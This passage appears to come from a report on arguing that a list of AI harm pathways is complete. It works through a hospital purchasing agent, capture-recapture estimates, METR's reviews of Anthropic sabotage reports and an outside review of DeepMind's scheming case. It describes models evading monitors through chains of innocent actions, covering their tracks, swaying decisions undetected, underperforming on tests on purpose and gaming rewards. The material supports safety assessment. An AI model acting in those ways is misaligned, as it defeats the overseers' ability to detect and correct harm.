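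*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes using the same fraction to decide when to release software. The fraction is an upper bound only on average, although the paper describes it as a conservative one. In the paper's simulation of 20 equally common defects, the estimate fell below the true figure in 47% of samples of 25 reports and 43% of samples of 50. The hospitals therefore shouldn't treat 15% as an upper limit.

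An organisation's record-keeping can also ruin the estimate, so that it no longer reflects how well anyone searched. If a clerk deletes duplicate reports, every pathway appears once and the estimate is 100%. The estimate is zero if the hospitals ask a second person to confirm every new finding and log the confirmation as a report, because then no pathway appears only once.

### What counts as one pathway

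Both methods require someone to judge whether two descriptions refer to the same pathway. Team A might write "the agent misreads a notice of delay" and Team B "the agent orders a substitute that doesn't fit". These could be two pathways or two parts of one. The table shows how the hospitals' estimate changes if a stricter or more generous reader compares the same two lists.

| Pathways judged to be on both lists | Estimated total | Found | Unlisted |
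|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| 12 | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| 16 | 30 | 28 | 2 |

In the study by Briand and colleagues, two people went through the inspectors' lists and merged different descriptions of the same defect. The hospitals should agree on a rule for matching descriptions before anyone compares the lists. For example, two descriptions could match if the same safeguard would break both chains at the same step.

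The Good-Turing estimate is just as sensitive to how paths are grouped. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini took 98 distinct paths in 100 attempts on one deliberately vulnerable system. If each distinct path counts separately, at least 96 of them appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next attempt takes a new path is at least 96%. Grouping the attempts by the weakness they exploited would probably give a much lower figure.

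How a team is paid can also affect how many pathways it reports. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that tracking the number of vulnerabilities found rewards volume over risk reduction. A team paid per pathway could report the glove fraud twelve times, once for each hospital.

### Fraudsters and severity

The 15% figure applies to the next report from the same people searching in the same way. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make a similar point about fuzzing, where the results depend on how a machine generates inputs and not on how people use the software. Fraudsters look for whatever the defenders have missed, so if the hospitals guard all 32 listed pathways well, the next successful fraud will probably use an unlisted one, whatever the estimate was. The estimate suits honest errors better, such as misreading an email, because people don't make them to get round a safeguard.

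Like recall, a count of unlisted pathways gives equal weight to minor and dangerous ones. The hospitals' safety argument allows an injury probability of 6 in 10,000 a year. Eight unlisted pathways to injury would fit within that limit if their probabilities averaged no more than 0.75 in 10,000, but a single pathway with a probability of 7 in 10,000 would exceed it.

One response is to weight what remains by severity. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) does this for requirements that a system might violate. A safety-critical requirement might have a weight of 1, for example, and a performance requirement a lower weight. The score is the total weight of the requirements whose violations testing has not yet exposed. The testers can assign weights in advance because they start with a list of requirements, but the hospitals can't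 weight a pathway that nobody has described.

They could instead apply capture-recapture only to pathways that might injure a patient. Suppose Team A found 5 of these and Team B found 4, with 2 in common. The formula gives a total of 10, of which the teams have found 7. With such small numbers, Chapman's 95% interval runs from about 5 to 13, so the teams could have missed anywhere from 0 to 6 of these pathways.

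### Accuracy in software inspections

Briand and colleagues tested capture-recapture on eight versions of software documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. They used data from two experiments in which professionals at NASA each searched documents alone. For every combination of inspectors, they compared the estimated number of defects with the actual number. The table shows the median error for small groups.

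| What the model allows for | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| No differences between inspectors or defects | 36% too low | 28% too low |
| Some inspectors are better than others | 45% too low | 34% too low |
| Some defects are easier to find than others | 52% too low | 28% too low |

The hospitals' formula is of the type in the middle row. If their estimate of 40 pathways were also 45% too low, the true total would be about 72, and 40 pathways would be unlisted instead of 8. This is only an illustration, because requirements documents are very different from a purchasing agent, but an error of that size would change most decisions.

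Estimates were more accurate with larger groups of inspectors. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models*, which used the same inspections, the best type of model allowed for some defects being easier to find than others. Its median error was 5% to 16% with four or more inspectors. Both analyses advise against using capture-recapture with fewer than four.

The hospitals could follow this advice without hiring anyone else. If each team has three members who write their lists alone, the analysts have six lists instead of two. They could then use the jackknife, the estimator that Briand and colleagues generally recommend. Its simplest form multiplies the number of pathways that only one person listed by (k − 1) / k, where k is the number of people, and adds the result to the number of pathways found. With 32 pathways, 12 of them on only one person's list, the estimated total is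 32 + 12 × 5/6 = 42.

Attempts to correct the errors in small groups were less successful. Briand and colleagues scaled up each estimate by the typical shortfall on the other documents. This improved the overall median, but some estimates became much too high while others were still far too low.

Rough estimates are easier to justify if the only decision is whether to search again. In *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors*, El Emam and Laitenberger (2001) simulated code inspections and found that using an estimate led to better decisions than never repeating an inspection. The method worked well when its assumptions held, but the hospitals can't assume that they do.

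People's own guesses may not be much worse. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors estimated what share of the defects they had found, and their median error was zero. This is more encouraging than the mechanics' failure to notice missing branches in a fault tree. But the inspectors were judging their own search of one document, and a median error of zero is possible even with large errors in both directions.

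The tests probably make capture-recapture look more accurate than it is. In the NASA specifications, the "known" defects were the ones people found later in development, so a defect that nobody found would not count as a miss. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* (Walia and Carver, 2008) argues that the models also need testing on naturally occurring defects before anyone applies them in real development. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues) concluded that the field still needed experience of using the method in practice.

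Shared blind spots, unequal visibility and copying all lower the estimate. The hospitals should therefore treat 8 as a likely minimum, unless the teams specialised or someone matched their lists too strictly. An estimate of 8 is a poor reason to stop searching, although a high estimate, such as 50 unlisted pathways, would be a good reason to continue.

### Use in AI red teaming

Nobody seems to have published a capture-recapture or Good-Turing estimate of what an AI red team missed. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports six measures of what its search found, including the rate of discovery, the number of threat categories covered and how much the findings differ from known attacks. The rate of discovery counts only unique vulnerabilities, so it omits the duplicates that both estimation methods need.

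The closest published use is probably *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which concerns ways of improving a model's performance through its prompts. It uses a formula by Chao to estimate the minimum number of items that a search has not yet found, based on f₁, the number seen once, and f₂, the number seen twice:

f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

If the hospitals' 60 reports include nine pathways that appear once and six that appear twice, the estimated minimum number of unlisted pathways is 9 × 8 / (2 × 7), or about five. According to the paper, its estimates cover only what its sampling process could still draw, and the draws are not fully independent. An AI red team would have the same problems, especially if its members share notes or use the same model to generate attacks.

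Red teams could collect the necessary data with little extra work by keeping duplicate reports and recording who found each pathway before anyone shared their findings. If a vendor then published that its two teams had found 24 and 20 pathways, with 12 in common, the hospitals could calculate the estimate themselves. They could also ask whether either team included anyone who had worked in a hospital.

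## The argument that a list of pathways is complete

The hospitals' analysts now have a map of 32 pathways and a rough estimate of how many they missed. The estimate doesn't show whether any missing pathway is serious, so the hospital group's board may ask for an argument that none is. Such an argument needs five premises:

1. The analysts have fixed the system, the setting, the harms that count and the period.
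2. Every pathway to one of those harms belongs to at least one of the map's categories.
3. The lists in those categories leave out nothing that would change the decision, alone or together.
4. The same is true of pathways that combine categories or build up over several events.
5. All of this will stay true until the next review.

If the premises are true, the map is comprehensive, because any serious pathway would lie within the scope and fall under one category or several.

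AI developers rarely argue explicitly that their list of pathways is complete. DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro rests on three threat models, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found no completeness argument for them and no sign that DeepMind had used a recognised method of hazard analysis. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) calls confidence that analysts have identified all the hazardous scenarios "fundamental" to a hazard-based safety case. At that point, its template refers readers to a separate argument about how people generated, reviewed and updated the scenarios.

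### Side-claims and defeaters

The outside reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes its three stages. Developers first build a positive case, then they and outside challengers look for reasons to doubt it, and finally someone judges whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

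In the positive case, developers have to justify every step that breaks a claim into smaller ones. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a developer who claims it could take an AI system offline within seven days of detecting a new kind of cyberattack. Three smaller claims support this, about monitoring incidents, revising the safety case and shutting the system down. But all three could be true and the process could still take a month because of delays between stages. The developer therefore needs a "side-claim" that the three activities follow one another without delay.

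A map also needs a side-claim, which is that its pathways are the ones that matter. Without it, showing that each of the 32 pathways is under control would not establish that the hospitals' agent is safe enough. The five premises spell out this side-claim. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's case found missing side-claims, among other faults.

A reason to doubt a safety case is called a defeater, and there are three kinds:

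- A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. For example, a storeroom clerk describes a serious pathway that isn't on the map.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. The map's cover sheet lists four ward nurses as reviewers, but two of them never opened it.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence and attacks the inference from it. Two teams did produce nearly identical lists, but both worked from the vendor's manual, so their agreement shows little.

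One serious pathway missing from a map is enough to rebut the claim that the map is comprehensive. The other two kinds of defeater are easier to overlook because they don't change how the map looks.

Small doubts about individual premises also add up. Barrett and colleagues studied a fragment of a safety case whose seven components all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). If the hospitals were 90% sure of each of the five premises and the doubts were independent, they could be only 59% sure that all five were true (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

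The 59% is only an illustration. The doubts are not independent, since analysts who overlook one of the agent's tools will also overlook every combination that involves it. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantifying confidence and one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend the numbers mainly for comparisons, such as finding the part of an argument that most needs work.

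### Whether the scope is fixed

DeepMind's safety case shows how analysts can get the scope wrong, even though it should be the easiest premise to establish because they only have to write it down. The outside reviewers worked without DeepMind's help, except that DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft at the end. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it.

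The reviewers found that the paper did not define "internal deployment" or "severe harm", and that its main claim changed from one part to another. In the diagram of the argument, the claim was that the model "could not" cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. In the abstract, the model was "almost certainly incapable" of it, and much of the text dealt only with severe harm through scheming. A list of ways to scheme might be comprehensive for the claim in the text, but it would omit the many pathways to severe harm without scheming, which the diagram's claim also covers.

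The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the safety case had informed the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only research. That uncertainty affects the map, because a map is comprehensive only in relation to a decision.

To continue, the reviewers drew their own model of the system, with eleven components, including the agent's memory, its tools, the monitors and the people who approve its work. DeepMind's tests covered only one of the eleven, the language model. An analyst who limited the purchasing agent's analysis in the same way would test whether the model can read an email correctly but leave out the notes, where one misreading can affect later orders.

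A carefully written scope can still describe work as managers imagine it rather than as people do it. Habli and colleagues give an example from intensive care. The written procedure requires nurses to have a prescription before they give a drug through a drip, but in an emergency a doctor may tell a nurse to give the drug before the prescription is written. An AI system that insisted on the prescription first could delay treatment, and someone who had read only the written procedure would not foresee this.

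The hospitals can reduce this problem by watching how wards order supplies before setting the scope, and by planning for cases they fail to notice. Habli and colleagues' template requires an argument that the system is safe enough both inside and outside its defined operating conditions. For example, if the scope covers only requests from the purchasing office, the analysts should also work out what the agent does when a ward emails it directly.

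### Whether the map will stay true

DeepMind meant its case to cover the model's "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers objected that this limit was informal and not tied to anything measurable. A model released after three months could have much better memory or more tools than the one DeepMind tested.

Nobody can promise that the world won't change before the next review. But the hospitals don't need to promise that if they treat the premise as a rule for withdrawing the map. The reviewers recommend three things:

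- triggers for a new assessment, such as a model update or a change in where people use the system
- a way for near misses and odd behaviour to reach the people who maintain the list of hazards
- explicit conditions under which the safety case no longer holds

The claim is then that the map is valid until the next review or the first trigger, whichever comes sooner. This still depends on someone noticing the trigger. If the vendor updates the model without telling its customers, the map lapses and the hospitals keep relying on it. Their contracts could require the vendor to notify them of updates.

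Some triggers lie outside the organisation. Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists the conditions under which its conclusions also apply to later models. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR wanted to add the condition that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, and argued that Anthropic's case against sabotage at other developers would otherwise be much weaker. Similarly, the hospitals' map could become outdated if a large supplier starts using its own AI agent to negotiate with theirs.

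### Whether the categories cover everything

The best support for this premise is a division that is exhaustive by logic, such as misuse, autonomous action and everything else. Any such division makes the premise true, but the premise then adds very little support for the claim that the list is complete. The argument depends on how well the analysts searched each category.

An informative division can be incomplete. DeepMind's three threat models (code, research and decision sabotage) help an analyst decide where to look, but they leave out, for example, the outside reviewers' pathway in which staff come to rely on a model too much. Even without sabotage, a model could write so much of a team's software that nobody understands it well enough to notice when something goes wrong.

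The hospitals can combine the two approaches by using informative categories and adding one for everything else. They should then count the findings that fall into the extra category. If five of the next ten do, the informative categories are a poor guide to how this agent causes harm, and the analysts should redraw them. If none do, that is only mild evidence that the categories fit, because people who search by category tend to find pathways that fit the categories.

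### Whether the lists leave out anything important

The claim that the list of pathways is complete is the hardest premise to defend. Analysts can support it with a good process, an independent review or a search that found nothing new.

Habli and colleagues ask for the argument to be supported by the process used to make the list. The hospitals could record that they went through every control action, asked staff in every role and looked at past incidents. But people can follow a sensible process and still miss a great deal, like the students who found about a third of the threats that applied to an online newspaper. A process can also turn into paperwork. Habli and colleagues mention that the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted the danger of safety cases becoming a bureaucratic exercise.

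The process used to make a list of pathways is good evidence that the list is complete only if someone has measured how many of the pathways that process usually finds. Without that measurement, the process shows that the analysts weren't careless, which matters if someone later asks who was to blame, but it provides little evidence about what the list is missing.

METR has published the best-known independent reviews of a list of AI pathways. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the premise that if each of Anthropic's nine pathways contributes little to the risk of catastrophe, then the overall risk of sabotage is low. It also rated the reasoning and the information behind this premise as sufficient.

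METR gave no reasons for this verdict, partly because it explained only its disagreements, and "sufficient" means that it found no problems or only minor ones. But Anthropic had not argued that its list was sufficient either, so readers have the opinions of two well-informed organisations but no argument to check.

The opinion still carries some weight because METR saw the unredacted report and Anthropic's internal review of it, asked for further evidence, and interviewed an employee to check the company's answers. METR was also willing to criticise. It raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier version of its review, and still had 3 significant and 9 minor issues in the final version.

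One of METR's minor criticisms was that Anthropic's two pathways for how a model could sabotage safety research did not adequately cover "steering", in which a model influences what a team decides to study. A model could run every experiment perfectly and still do harm by persuading the team to run the wrong ones. METR evidently looked for gaps, at least within the listed pathways.

In its 2026 review, METR gave the same verdict on eight pathways, again without giving reasons. Anthropic had dropped leaks from the list, and METR did not comment on the change. The two verdicts are consistent if leaks contribute very little to catastrophe, as Anthropic believed. But anyone publishing an argument for the list would have had to explain why leaks belonged on it in October but not in March.

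METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An uneventful period is evidence against unlisted pathways as well as listed ones, which is an advantage over a list. But it is weak evidence against slow pathways, such as a backdoor that a later model will exploit, because these cause no incident in the first few weeks. People can also fail to notice incidents, as with Anthropic's three break-ins, the earliest of which went undiscovered for about three months.

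Independence is also a matter of degree. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of the 2026 review. METR reports that Anthropic's only redactions led METR to reword one minor issue, and that it wants to limit such powers in future.

A second review adds most when the reviewers would notice different things. Barrett and colleagues give a formula for this. Let C be the claim that the lists omit nothing important, E₁ the fact that a first review found no omission, and E₂ the same result from a second review:

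P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

Suppose the hospitals are 60% confident in C after one review. They hire a second reviewer with the same background, who would have only a 5% chance of spotting an omission the first missed. The chance that this reviewer finds nothing is 98% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95), so finding nothing raises the hospitals' confidence only to 61% (0.6 / 0.98). If they instead ask a ward nurse with a 50% chance of spotting such an omission, the chance of finding nothing is 80% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), and finding nothing raises their confidence to 75% (0.6 / 0.8).

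### Failed searches and unconceived alternatives

Philosophers of science have argued for years about how much people can conclude from their failure to think of something. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford describes the problem of unconceived alternatives. According to Votsis's review of the book, Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the available evidence supported about as well as the ones they accepted. His examples include the theories of heredity held by Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann. Later scientists did think of the alternatives, and Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably overlooking some too.

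The same reasoning applies to a map. If experts have regularly failed to imagine how a system would cause harm, the hospitals' analysts should expect that they have missed some pathways too, however hard they tried.

Philosophers disagree about how much Stanford's argument proves. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don’t know can’t hurt you*, defended scientific realism against it, which is roughly the view that our best theories are true or close to it. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, says that Chakravartty considers the argument a red herring, but Magnus thinks we can learn something important from it about why science falls short. The problem is worse for a map, whoever is right about science, because patients can be harmed through a pathway that nobody has conceived.

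Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) take a more hopeful view. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, they argue that failing to find an alternative to a theory can make the theory more probable. They reason that scientists are more likely to search in vain if few alternatives exist, and that a theory with few possible rivals is more likely to be right.

For a map, the condition is easy to state. A failed search is evidence that nothing important is missing only if the search would have had some chance of finding it. Let M mean that an important pathway is missing, F that the search found none, and d the chance that the search would have found one if it existed. Bayes' theorem gives:

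P(M | F) = P(M) × (1 − d) / [P(M) × (1 − d) + 1 − P(M)]

If d is zero, the failed search changes nothing. It also changes nothing for someone who was already certain whether M was true. Suppose that the hospitals start out thinking there is a 50% chance that an important pathway is missing:

| Chance that the search would have found it | Probability that it is missing, after the search fails |
|---|---|
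| 80% | 17% |
| 10% | 47% |
| Either 80% or 10%, equally likely | 35% |

The last row is the most realistic, because the hospitals don't know how good their search was. In that row, the failed search lowers the probability of a missing pathway from 50% to 35%, but it also raises the probability that the search was poor from 50% to 61%.

*The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) discusses this second explanation, that scientists "just have not been diligent or clever enough". It suggests looking at how often comparable theories in the field have passed their tests. If they usually have, a scarcity of possible alternatives would explain that success, but scientists' lack of diligence or cleverness would not. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) agrees that the argument needs this sort of support, because there may be alternatives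 that nobody has thought of.

The hospitals could build up a record by checking, after every incident, whether the pathway was already on the map. To measure d more directly, the analysts could remove ten known pathways from the map and ask a new team to look for what is missing, much as Mills planted defects in software. If the team finds eight of the ten, d is about 80% for pathways of that kind. It may be far lower for pathways that nobody has thought of, which the test can't include.

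The no-alternatives argument has critics even within physics, where its defenders often apply it:

- Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, points out that the original proof assumes that the number of alternatives doesn't depend on how complex the problem is. He proves a more general version.
- van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof begs the question. In his view, it can't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept that theories can gain support without new observations.
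- Tushar Menon has argued that the effect is significant only if people start with implausible beliefs about the number of alternatives. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* answers that the necessary beliefs are reasonable in a successful research field.

The answer to Menon doesn't help the hospitals much, because the analysis of AI purchasing agents has no record of success yet. There may also be few candidates for a new theory in physics, since it has to fit many existing observations, whereas a new pathway to injury only has to be possible in one of twelve hospitals, and there are probably thousands of such pathways. Stanford's pessimism is therefore the better starting point for anyone who claims that a list is complete. A search that finds no new pathways can still support the weaker claim that nothing important is missing, but only to the extent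 that the hospitals know how good the search was.

### Whether combinations are covered

The analysts can look for combinations by comparing the pathways two at a time. With 32 pathways, there are 992 ordered pairs in which the first pathway might enable the second. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 83 hours. Sequences of three would take almost 2,500 hours (29,760 × 5 minutes), so nobody will check them all.

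Even that would cover only combinations of pathways already on the map. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's case describe how an AI model could link many innocent-looking actions, such as reading a file, calling another program or changing a setting. No single action would alert a monitor or appear on a list of harmful actions.

The steps can also be far apart. In another of the reviewers' examples, a model that helps train robots sets their grip limit 5% to 10% above the range engineers have tested. In the laboratory, this looks like ordinary variation between experiments. Months later, a manufacturer uses the same settings in robots that work around people, perhaps in a hospital. If one of them then injures someone, the injury is difficult to trace back to the model, and the people who analyse the robot may never have heard of the model.

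METR found a similar gap in a February 2026 draft of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6. The draft limited its overall assessment to the model's use inside the company. METR objected that this seemed to exclude, by assumption, a case in which harmful tendencies spread among copies of the model outside the company and then reach the copies inside. METR removed this objection after Anthropic revised the report, but kept a related concern that a message which triggers bad behaviour in the model might also work on the AI monitors meant to catch that behaviour.

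Analysts can answer part of this objection by checking safeguards instead of pairs. Suppose the hospitals rely on ten safeguards, such as the overseers' checks and the £20,000 limit. The analysts ask whether each of the 32 pathways would weaken each safeguard, which makes 320 questions. If a pathway would weaken a safeguard, they review everything that the safeguard was supposed to stop. This would catch the case in which a year of accurate orders leads the overseers to stop reading them, because the analysts would then review every pathway that the overseers were supposed to stop.

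This method covers long sequences as well as short ones, because the number of events that weakened the safeguard doesn't matter. But it misses a sequence if the first step isn't on the map or if no safeguard is meant to prevent the last step. The premise about combinations therefore can't be stronger than the premise about the lists.

### What completeness means in the nuclear industry

Nuclear engineers have faced the same question. In 1975 the US Reactor Safety Study estimated how likely a severe accident was at a nuclear power plant, using fault trees and event trees, which trace the possible consequences of an initial failure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study.

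The Lewis report of 1978 concluded that it is conceptually impossible to make such trees complete in a mathematical sense, so any calculation based on them remains open to revision. In the group's view, analysts' approach to completeness matters, as does their ability to show with reasonable assurance that they have left out only small contributions to the risk. This is close to the distinction between a complete map and a comprehensive one. The group still recommended wider use of the method in regulation, but it also found that the study had understated its uncertainty.

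The Commission's guidance now uses the term "completeness uncertainty" for risks that the calculation leaves out. It separates this from uncertainty about the numbers in a model and about whether the model is right. Analysts may leave out a risk they know about, for example because they haven't yet modelled fires, or one they don't know about.

The hospitals can estimate the most that a known omission could add to the total. If they leave out failures of the internet connection, they can look up how often it has failed and how long the wards can manage without it. They can't do this for a pathway that nobody has thought of. For such pathways, nuclear regulators don't rely on the list alone, but on safety margins and several layers of protection that help whatever the cause of an accident.

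The precedent has limits. A reactor's design changes slowly, and operators around the world have decades of records to compare with the trees. The vendor may replace the purchasing agent's model several times a year, so the hospitals will have much less experience with which to show that they left out only small contributions.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a careful argument for all five premises could contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include that possibility in an estimate of risk. Let X be the harm and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

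P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety case estimates only P(X | A), the probability of harm if the argument is sound. Suppose that it puts this at one in a million. There is also a 1% chance that the analysts missed a pathway, in which case the probability of harm is one in a thousand. The total is:

0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 11 in a million

The real risk is eleven times the figure in the safety case, and almost all of it comes from the missed pathway. If the developer spent a year on better safeguards for the listed pathways and halved their risk, the total would fall only to about 10.5 in a million. Halving the chance of a missed pathway would reduce it to about 6 in a million.

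Experts have made mistakes like this when the stakes were high. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had left the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, out of their model, even though they understood the physics involved. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

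A flawed argument doesn't always lead to harm. The safety case for an American particle accelerator relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions in space. Five years after the accelerator began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had been destroyed, so its survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. They corrected for this and found that the risk was still extremely small.

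Nobody can measure the formula's inputs precisely. To estimate the chance that an argument is flawed, Ord and colleagues start from the share of scientific papers that journals retract. One study estimated that this share would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The true rate of serious flaws is probably higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted. No comparable figure exists for maps of harm pathways. The probability of harm if the argument is flawed is even harder to estimate, and the one in a thousand used above is only an assumption.

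When an argument puts a risk at one in a million, the real risk could be much higher than the estimate but hardly any lower. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary risks, the real risk could just as well be lower as higher.

The problem is therefore less severe for the hospitals, whose limit is 1 in 1,000. Their listed pathways add up to 4 in 10,000. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, the case where it is sound contributes 3.6 in 10,000 to the total risk, which leaves 6.4 in 10,000 for the case where it is flawed. The hospitals would stay within the limit if the risk given a flawed argument were at most 64 in 10,000. They could defend such a figure with their own records of shortages and injuries, whereas a developer who claims one in a million has no such records.

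Ord and colleagues argue that safety arguments can still be useful under the formula, even though any of them could be mistaken, because adding a second, independent argument reduces the chance that they all fail. They praise a 2008 analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider at CERN could create a dangerous black hole. Its first argument was that any such black hole would quickly decay. In case that was wrong, the analysis also gave reasons to think that similar black holes from natural collisions would already have revealed the danger. Its third argument was that certain dense stars have lived a long time, whereas a dangerous kind of black hole would have destroyed them.

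The hospitals could also support their case with a safeguard that doesn't depend on the map. For example, each could keep a three-day reserve of infusion sets that the agent can't order, count or move. If the map has a 10% chance of missing a serious shortage and the reserve has a 10% chance of failing in one, the chance that both fail is 1%, provided the failures are independent. They wouldn't be independent if the storeroom filled the reserve from the same delivery of sets that don't fit the pumps.

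## The argument that every pathway needs the same capability

A developer could try to avoid relying on a complete list. If every pathway to a harm requires the same capability and the system lacks it, nobody needs to find the unlisted pathways, because they can't lead anywhere. The argument has two premises:

1. Every pathway from the system to the harm requires capability C.
2. The system lacks C.

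If every pathway to a harm requires the same capability, and a system lacks that capability, then the system can't cause the harm. This argument is attractive because a developer can test for the capability without having thought of every pathway.

However, the first premise is a claim about all pathways, including any that nobody has thought of. A single unlisted pathway that doesn't need C would make it false, so the developer still has to rule out such pathways.

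The premise is easiest to defend when the requirement comes from how people built the system. Suppose the purchasing agent can spend the hospitals' money only through the ordering tool. Disconnecting the tool would then block every way it could overspend. The analysts could be wrong, for instance if the agent can also order through a supplier's website, but they can check its accounts and connections. They have no similar way to check that every injury would require an ability such as deception.

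Suppose the vendor claims exactly that. Let C mean that the agent is able to deceive the overseers:

P(injury) ≤ P(C) × P(injury by a pathway that needs C | C) + P(injury by any other pathway)

If tests leave a 2% chance that the agent has the ability, and an agent with the ability would have a 1 in 100 chance per year of injuring a patient through deception, the first term is 2 in 10,000. The hospitals' limit is 10 in 10,000, which leaves 8 in 10,000 for pathways without deception, such as the infusion-set failure. More tests for deception would reduce only the first term.

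### DeepMind's two capabilities

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) makes an argument of this kind about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Stealth is the ability to get round oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant facts about the model's setting.

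According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind's first premise is that a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these capabilities.

Whether severe harm requires both stealth and awareness, or only one of them, matters a great deal. Suppose tests leave a 5% chance that a model has enough stealth and, independently, a 20% chance that it has enough awareness. The chance that the model has what it needs is then 1% if severe harm requires both, and 24% if either is sufficient.

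The reviewers thought either awareness or stealth alone might be sufficient for a model to cause harm. A model without much awareness could find the facts it needs in its instructions, and a model without stealth could do harm openly if the people around it approved. They therefore recommended that DeepMind argue that the model lacks both.

DeepMind's evidence that awareness is necessary consists of two works by other researchers, which it describes as expert consensus. Cotra (2022) describes a model that deceives its overseers by reasoning about how they train and use it. The reviewers accept this as evidence that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but not that it requires any particular minimum. Ngo and colleagues (2024) also discuss failures that need no awareness, such as a model that earns high marks without doing what its developers wanted.

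DeepMind supports its claim about stealth by comparing models with employees. It argues that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers found no worked examples or data behind this. The comparison also assumes that people supervise AI systems as closely as they supervise colleagues. DeepMind itself lists reasons for doubt: a model may act faster than a person, have more opportunities to cause harm, and produce more code than anyone can review carefully.

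Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states a narrower version of the first premise, that models need the two capabilities to cause severe harm through code sabotage, research sabotage or decision sabotage. These are the three threats that the company expects to be important. The narrower premise is easier to believe, but it no longer covers every pathway, and a pathway outside the three threats might need neither capability.

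### What the tests measured

To support the second premise, DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and has to resolve as many requests as possible. It can work faster by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. In one awareness test, the model's settings limit how much it can write at a time. It can finish a longer task only if it notices the limit and changes the settings.

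The reviewers judged how strongly the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro supported three claims:

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The model performs poorly on the tests | Moderate support | Moderate support |
| The tests reflect the ability that matters | Moderate support | Weak support |
| The model lacks that ability | Weak support | Weak support |

DeepMind's argument depends on the last row. The reviewers judged the support for a claim by asking how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without the ability would fail a test 95% of the time, and a model with it would fail 60% of the time because it plans badly or struggles with the tools. Someone who was 50% sure before the test that the model lacked the ability should be only 61% sure after it fails (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60)).

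More tests help only if they measure different things. Nine of the eleven awareness tests require the model to notice that it must change a configuration file, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. They found two of the five stealth tests informative. In one, the model has to cover its tracks, and in the other it has to get past an automated monitor. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both. But in a test of decision sabotage, current models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time. The reviewers think this test measures persuasion more than stealth, but the result should still worry a company that relies on people to oversee its models.

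A model might also do badly on the tests on purpose. DeepMind acknowledges this limitation, and the reviewers conclude that the scores are only a lower bound on what the model can do. They add that systems capable of severe harm usually have to keep their probability of failure to around one in a billion. No known method can establish such a figure by testing a system's behaviour alone.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital as counterexamples

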